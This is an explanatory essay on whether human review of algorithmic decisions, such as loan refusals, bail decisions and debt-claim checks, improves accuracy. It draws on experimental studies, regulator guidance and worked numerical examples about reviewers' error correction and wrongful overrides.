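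In this example, an officer who spoils only 3% of the model's correct decisions makes the outcomes less accurate than the model's alone. The model makes 11.5 correct decisions for every error, so a small rise in the share of correct decisions she spoils (f) cancels a large rise in the share of errors she corrects (c). She lowers accuracy if f is above 2.6%. For a yes-or-no decision, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

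The loss of 36 combines a gain in one group with a larger loss in the other. With the same c and f, the officers would gain 56 correct decisions among the 1,000 self-employed applicants, for whom the model errs in 26% of cases, and lose 92 among the 9,000 salaried ones. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. A bank that considered wrongful refusals worse than wrongful approvals could reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy.

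Many experiments instead measure whether people do better with AI than without it. A bank can use the results to decide whether to give its loan officers a model, but not whether to add loan officers to a model it already has.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

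That baseline is a little strict, because the better of two measured scores tends to include some luck. The average also conceals a lot of variation:

| Experiments | Combination against the better of human or AI |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
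| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In one of the studies, people used AI systems to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. Both systems were right 73% of the time. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have rejected at least 5% of the AI's correct answers. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

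If these findings are right, human review works worst on the tasks where organisations have the best reason to use AI, and there will be more such tasks as systems improve. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference in the experiments. But the experiments ended in mid-2023, so few involved the language models that staff use now. They also mostly tested one arrangement, in which a person makes the final choice after seeing the AI's output (more than 95% of the systems).

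### Law students checking debt claims

A more recent experiment had a better result, although the AI was stronger than the people. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied rulings that a court makes when the defendant doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff may be the only people who check the claim. They have an average of four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

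The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks seven requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case, and compared 204 reviews made with the assistant to 204 made without it.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
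| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| **Average** | **88%** | **93%** | **94%** |

With the assistant, the students were about five percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time, which is good evidence for giving it to people who do this work. There is much weaker evidence that people improve on the assistant's own accuracy. The students did so by only about one point, a difference Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. Still, the assistant was better than the unaided students on every requirement, and earlier experiments suggest that in such cases adding people would lower accuracy.

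The results for the most serious defects, those that should have prevented any judgment of the claim, rest on only 11 reviews per group. The students caught eight of these defects without the assistant and nine with it.

The court did much worse. The researchers found such a fault in six of 92 sampled requests for default judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. The students had more time and an explicit checklist, and they were also stricter. Without the assistant, they wrongly found a serious defect in 18% of the cases that had none. A bank that measured c in a quiet training room could therefore badly overestimate how many errors its staff would catch on a busy day.

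### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, lowers c. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's output without good reason, and it raises f. Accepting an answer takes less effort than checking it, which encourages automation bias. Aversion often starts when people see an algorithm make a mistake, after which they can lose trust in it even if it still does better than a person.

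A reviewer can also miss an error because she doesn't know the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Similarly, a loan officer would notice a monthly income of 25,000 euros where the payslip shows 2,500, but not that the model underestimates self-employed applicants.

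Everyone in this experiment saw the AI's suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people would have caught without them. Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance more directly, by counting the cases in which students with the assistant accepted a wrong answer from it while students without it answered correctly. They found only a few such cases for each requirement, and the students caught most of the AI's mistakes.

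Half of Beck's participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the other participants did, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

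Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. This isn't good evidence that sceptics would make better reviewers at work, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions. With a model that is right 92% of the time, that habit could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

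### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people, who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose did well.

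A third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference, as people followed both AIs equally often. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one candidate was two steps higher than for the other, people chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

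The biased AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. Advice that people mostly disregard can have this effect because it pushes thousands of choices in the same direction, while people's own reasons for disagreeing vary.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The professionals didn't remove the AI's bias, but they probably diluted it, since the generic AI on its own would have applied its preference for men in every case. Gaudeul and colleagues also write that people overrode the fair AI partly to satisfy their own prejudices. Their data support a weaker claim, because people's stated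 preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from the University of Washington's hiring experiment, where most people followed the biased AI. Such conflicts are common. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that studies disagree about whether even experts show automation bias. They blame vague task descriptions and too little testing with intended users. An organisation therefore can't tell whether its reviewers will trust a system too much or too little without measuring both c and f.

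### Judges who override risk scores

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from studies of American judges, who in many places see a risk score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The judges' errors are hard to measure because, as with refused loans, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, where the 62 judges were assigned almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers used those judges' results to estimate how all defendants below that score would behave if released. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict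 it equally well.

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. On average, their choices raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random.

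The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court could not have told them apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

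A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in which the judge was randomly either shown or not shown a risk assessment. The judge's decisions differed from the assessment's recommendations in 30% of cases without it and about 25% with it, but seeing it did not significantly improve the decisions. Following the recommendations in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

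The two studies test different things about the algorithm. In Dane County, the assessment recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases where the judge didn't see it, and the judge imposed it in 25%. Most people don't reoffend before trial, and only 5% of cases led to a new violent offence, so the harsher decision-maker will tend to look less accurate. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in harshness by holding the release rate fixed. A bank would face the same ambiguity if its officers did better than its model, because the model might rank applicants well but use a bad threshold. The bank could then change the threshold instead of reviewing every file.

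Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, even when the risk predictions stayed the same (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Albright's interpretation is that a mistake harms a judge less if the algorithm recommended it. Similarly, a loan officer who approves someone against the model's advice would be blamed for a default, but nobody would be blamed for a mistaken refusal that agreed with the model.

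Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### From one session to daily work

Experiments with volunteers may overstate or understate how well reviewers catch errors. Volunteers know less than trained staff, which should lower c. Beck's participants earned £1.95 for the task and would never meet anyone affected by a mistake. But more than half of the cases that counted contained errors, and people who expect errors probably look harder than an officer who finds one in every 12 or 13 files.

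Using professionals solves only part of the problem. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had to guess who was good at adding up numbers, and their experience had done little to prepare them for that. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with experts and those with other participants. This is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because few of the tasks resembled the experts' daily work.

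A bigger gap in the research is how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examined 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. It proposes measuring several effects separately. For example, loan officers might decide 85% of cases correctly without a model, 90% on their first day with one and 87% after six months, but only 82% on their own if the model then broke down.

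- The **immediate effect** is the gain of 5 points on the first day.
- The **habituation effect** is the loss of 3 points over the next six months.
- The **global effect** is the remaining gain of 2 points, compared with never having had the model.
- The **skilling effect** is the loss of 3 points in what the officers can do without it.

A one-day experiment would show only the 5-point gain. Habituation can also help if people gradually learn when the system is reliable. That depends partly on whether they find out about their mistakes, and a loan officer who wrongly refuses someone a loan never finds out. In medicine, alert fatigue is another danger, because after too many false alarms, staff start to ignore the correct ones too.

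Trials that show the AI's advice in some cases and hide it in others have a further weakness if the same person decides both kinds of case. In Dane County, months of seeing risk assessments could have changed how the judge thought about cases where the assessment was hidden. An earlier analysis of that trial found no sign of this, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that its test may have been too weak to detect it.

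Long experience doesn't guarantee good overrides either, since the judges who outperformed the algorithm had about as many years on the bench as those who did worse. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which should show whether court staff still catch the assistant's mistakes after they stop expecting any.

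## What makes human review effective

In the earlier example, loan officers corrected 30% of the model's errors and wrongly overrode 3% of its correct decisions, so 10,000 applicants got 36 fewer correct decisions than they would have from the model alone. The bank can try to improve both percentages by giving officers more authority, time and information, or it can change which files they review. Regulators have described in detail what reviewers need, but there is much less evidence about how much each of these things helps.

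### What regulators ask for

Under the GDPR, a token check does not stop a decision from being solely automated. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, explains what a genuine review involves. The authority, known as the AP, issued its final guidance on 23 July 2025, under the same four headings of people, technology, process and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The consultation document gives examples of how each condition matters in practice:

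| What a reviewer needs | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Authority to overrule the system | Polish employment staff rarely corrected an algorithm because the system recorded every change and they feared punishment |
| Competence | A reviewer who doesn't know how the system reaches its results has to redo the whole assessment |
| Time | Social media moderators had only a few seconds for each post |
| Facts beyond the score | Software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a reviewer sees that he was at the dentist |
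| Freedom to use judgement | An insurer's agent tells reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often |

The Polish staff had formal authority to change the algorithm's results, but some of their managers discouraged or prohibited it, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, adds that reviewers need suitable intentions. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review.

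From December 2027, the AI Act will divide responsibility for overseeing listed high-risk systems between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reverse its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could therefore cite an override button as evidence of compliance, and a bank using the system could cite its training course, even if the bank's staff never overrode a decision.

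The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Public officials there also have an older duty to inquire, which means they must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. The House of Lords established this in a case about a 1976 order by the education secretary, which required a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's school reforms. The court ruled the order unlawful.

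The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the Tameside duty to AI in local government, and warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the source and quality of key inputs. An official who refuses a benefit after reading only a risk score would be in a weak position. But *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* explains that the duty is part of the law on rationality, so a court would ask whether the authority's inquiries were reasonable, not whether they were thorough. The duty binds public bodies, so it would not help the loan applicant against her bank.

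### Judging before seeing the score

An officer who first sees "45%, refuse" may treat that as a starting point and look for reasons to agree. The AP calls this anchoring and cites research in which people were more likely to judge something a risk if they saw an algorithm's risk score. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

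The AP therefore suggests that reviewers sometimes decide before they see the algorithm's output, but it gives no experimental results to support this. In the earlier experiment on warnings about GPT-4o's advice, everyone answered before seeing the advice, yet many people still accepted bad advice. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether answering first helped at all.

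This method is also useful to a bank because it records what officers would have decided without seeing the model's score. The bank could hide the score on a random tenth of files until the officer has entered a decision, then compare those decisions with the model's and, eventually, with repayments.

### Explanations and feedback

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people making choices with right and wrong answers. People who got AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of this gain came from the advice, since people who got an explanation did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got AI advice without one (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a difference of 0.09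 is about one percentage point.

Even the one point may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Explanations can also do harm. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when the software recommended the wrong antidepressant and gave a simple, easily understood explanation.

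Reviewers might make better use of explanations if they found out afterwards whether they or the AI had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI to the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did worse (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it did better on average (g = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

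Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random. The tasks that came with feedback may have suited people better, although the pattern remained when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies. On the other hand, the typical study gave people only about 30 decisions in one session, which is little time to learn.

Loan officers get feedback on their own decisions late or never, so the bank could have them practice on old loan files and show them after each one whether the borrower repaid. The evidence that this helps is only suggestive, but the bank already has the files.

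### Information about bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide more fairly if they can see how biased an AI is. In the experiment, 48 Americans without relevant expertise decided whether to grant parole based on profiles adapted from real criminal records. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the charts and the recommendations, and the recommendations were right half the time.

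The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups of candidates. The last row of the table shows the calculated average gap that luck alone would produce for an unbiased person who gets 60% of cases right.

| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap between male and female candidates | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
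| Gap between Black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. But participants made more decisions with the charts, and chance differences in accuracy between groups tend to shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone who judges only four men and four women can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. The researchers report that they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers beforehand and found it non-significant, but the measured gaps still shrink just as they would if nobody had been biased and the charts had no effect.

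Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, and the charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. Participants found the system harder to use with the charts. The Joint Research Centre's warning to recruiters and bankers had no detectable effect either, so a bank that knows its model is biased should correct the model rather than expect officers to compensate for the bias.

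### A second reviewer

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects, with a documented way of settling disagreements. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

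The effect of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two officers independently review the 10,000 loan applications, and each corrects 30% of errors and spoils 3% of correct decisions. If either officer alone can override the model, they correct 408 errors but spoil 544 correct decisions, a net loss of 136. If both must agree to override it, they correct 72 errors and spoil eight correct decisions, a net gain of 64, but 728 of the model's 800 errors remain.

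Two officers who read the same file would make many of the same mistakes, for example if it doesn't mention the applicant's hospital stay. A second officer is therefore more useful if they have different information, such as from phoning the applicant. They should also decide before hearing the first officer's opinion. Daish and colleagues cite research in which groups made more accurate and less biased decisions, but also note that the wish for consensus can override good judgement.

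### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A bank can also have officers review only the cases where the model's estimate is least certain. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applications have estimates near the threshold, the model gets 30% of them wrong, and the officers are no more accurate than before.

| Model's estimate | Applications | Model errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net change |
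| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the threshold | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 21 | +69 |
| Far from the threshold | 9,000 | 500 | 150 | 255 | −105 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **800** | **240** | **276** | **−36** |

When the officers review only the doubtful cases, they add 69 correct decisions instead of losing 36, with a tenth of the work. With these percentages, review improves accuracy wherever the model is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. But files that are difficult for the model may also be difficult for people. If officers wrongly overrode 13% of the model's correct decisions in the doubtful group, the gain would disappear.

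The bigger problem is confident errors. In this example, 500 of the 800 errors are in files no officer would open. A worse mistake in the loan applicant's record would make a review less likely. Her estimate of 45% would get her a review, but if the stranger whose record she was given had missed three payments instead of one, her estimate would be 14%, and the software would treat her refusal as a clear case.

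The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to a person. Even a system that detects uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way for it to stop. As an example of better design, the EDPS suggests that welfare software alert an official when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. The bank could similarly send officers every case in which records conflict, the applicant is self-employed or the applicant objects.

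Officers should also review a random sample of the clear cases. A sample of 300 would contain about 17 errors, but officers working as usual would catch only five of them. So for this sample, they should phone the applicants and check the records with them.

### Checking that review is real

Organisations can easily count overrides, but the number means little without knowing how many errors there were to find. Here are three banks with 10,000 applications each and an override rate of 1%:

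| Model errors | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 800 | 100 | 100 | 700 |
| 800 | 100 | 8 | 884 |

The first bank has an excellent model and perfect reviewers. The second bank's reviewers miss most errors, and the third's overrides are no better than random. A low override rate can also mean that staff are afraid to disagree, as in Poland, so it is still a reason to investigate. In 2019 the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). The law might treat decisions reviewed this way as solely automated.

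Planted test cases directly measure what reviewers catch. The AP compares them to mystery shopping, in which a company sends fake customers to test its staff. The bank could add files with known errors to the officers' normal work and remove them before they affect anyone. If officers caught 15 of 50, their true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%, so the bank would need a few hundred files to detect a modest improvement. The test also has to include files that the model got right, because otherwise an officer who overrode everything would get a perfect score. The errors should resemble the model's real ones, since people find typing mistakes much more easily than errors of judgement.

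An officer who closes a ten-page file after 15 seconds has not read it, but a time of 20 minutes does not prove that a review happened, because the officer may have been away from the desk. The AP sets no standard review time because decisions differ, and suggests going through the process with reviewers to find out how long it takes. The EDPS recommends setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during reviews.

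Records can show what the reviewer considered. In October 2026 Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student in Texas, asked Colorado to require such records, made at the time of the decision, as Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes. For the loan applicant, a useful record might be:

> Before seeing the score, I decided I would approve this loan if the missed payment was a mistake. The applicant did not list a loan from this lender. I phoned her on 3 December, and she said she had never borrowed from it. The credit bureau confirmed on 4 December that the record belongs to someone else. The corrected estimate is 65%. I approved the loan.

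A note that says only "file reviewed, decision confirmed" would fit any case. Officers could invent the details in a fuller note, so the bank should compare a sample of notes with phone logs and the documents officers opened. The EDPS suggests checking, for example, 10% of decision logs, including favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

Appeals provide evidence from outside the bank, though only about people who complain. The bank should record why each appeal succeeded. If the decisive fact was already in the file, the first officer missed it. If only the applicant knew it, the officer should have asked her, or the bank should have given officers time to ask.

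As the AP warns, this monitoring can make officers less willing to disagree with the model. The bank should tell them that it will examine their agreement with the model, whether correct or not, as closely as their overrides, and that it won't punish honest mistakes.

### When reviewers take the blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. People are bad at catching algorithms' errors, so the rules give false reassurance and help agencies justify systems they should not use. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer instead of the managers who chose the system. The AP reports that Green and Ben Wagner discussed this danger at a 2024 event, and likens such review to a band-aid on a broken process.

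Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" concerns the same transfer of blame. The EDPS quotes her argument that people perform badly when they must suddenly take over in an emergency, as in an Air France crash. It also describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show. US investigators found that the driver's distraction kept her from acting in time, but also criticised Uber's system for doing too little to keep her attentive. A loan officer has more time than a driver but, like the driver, must stay alert for rare errors.

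Green's objection is strongest where an organisation relies on review to make a bad system acceptable. The EDPS checklist partly supports this objection, stating that a system that needs frequent human intervention should not go into use until its developers have fixed it. The objection is weaker where the system performs well without review and officers are there to hear facts missing from the file.

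### Proving that review works before launch

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get approval after a public review. The AP's milder advice is to test the algorithm together with its reviewers before launch, to find out how much time they need and what knowledge or data they lack. The law firm DLA Piper likewise advises buyers to test a supplier's claims about explanations and controls against the way the buyers' own staff will work.

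The bank could have officers review 2,000 old loans at their normal pace and require that clearly more than half of their overrides be right. They would probably make about 100 overrides. If 60 were right, the true share could plausibly be between 50% and 69%, so the bank would need a larger test to be confident of a benefit.

The bank could run a trial to measure what officers would learn by phoning applicants, which old files can't show. It could randomly choose half of its planned refusals for a call before the refusal letters go out, then compare the number of corrected records and reversed decisions in each half. It would have an answer within weeks, without waiting to see who repays.

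The bank has good reason to give the same test to staff who work without AI, even if nobody demanded such proof from them before, because it needs to know which arrangement makes fewer mistakes. People can miss serious faults without AI, as the Los Angeles court did with debt claims. If the review fails its test, the bank may still be able to use the model where the law allows solely automated decisions. It would then have to tell applicants that software made the decision and let them ask for a person, instead of claiming that an officer had already decided.
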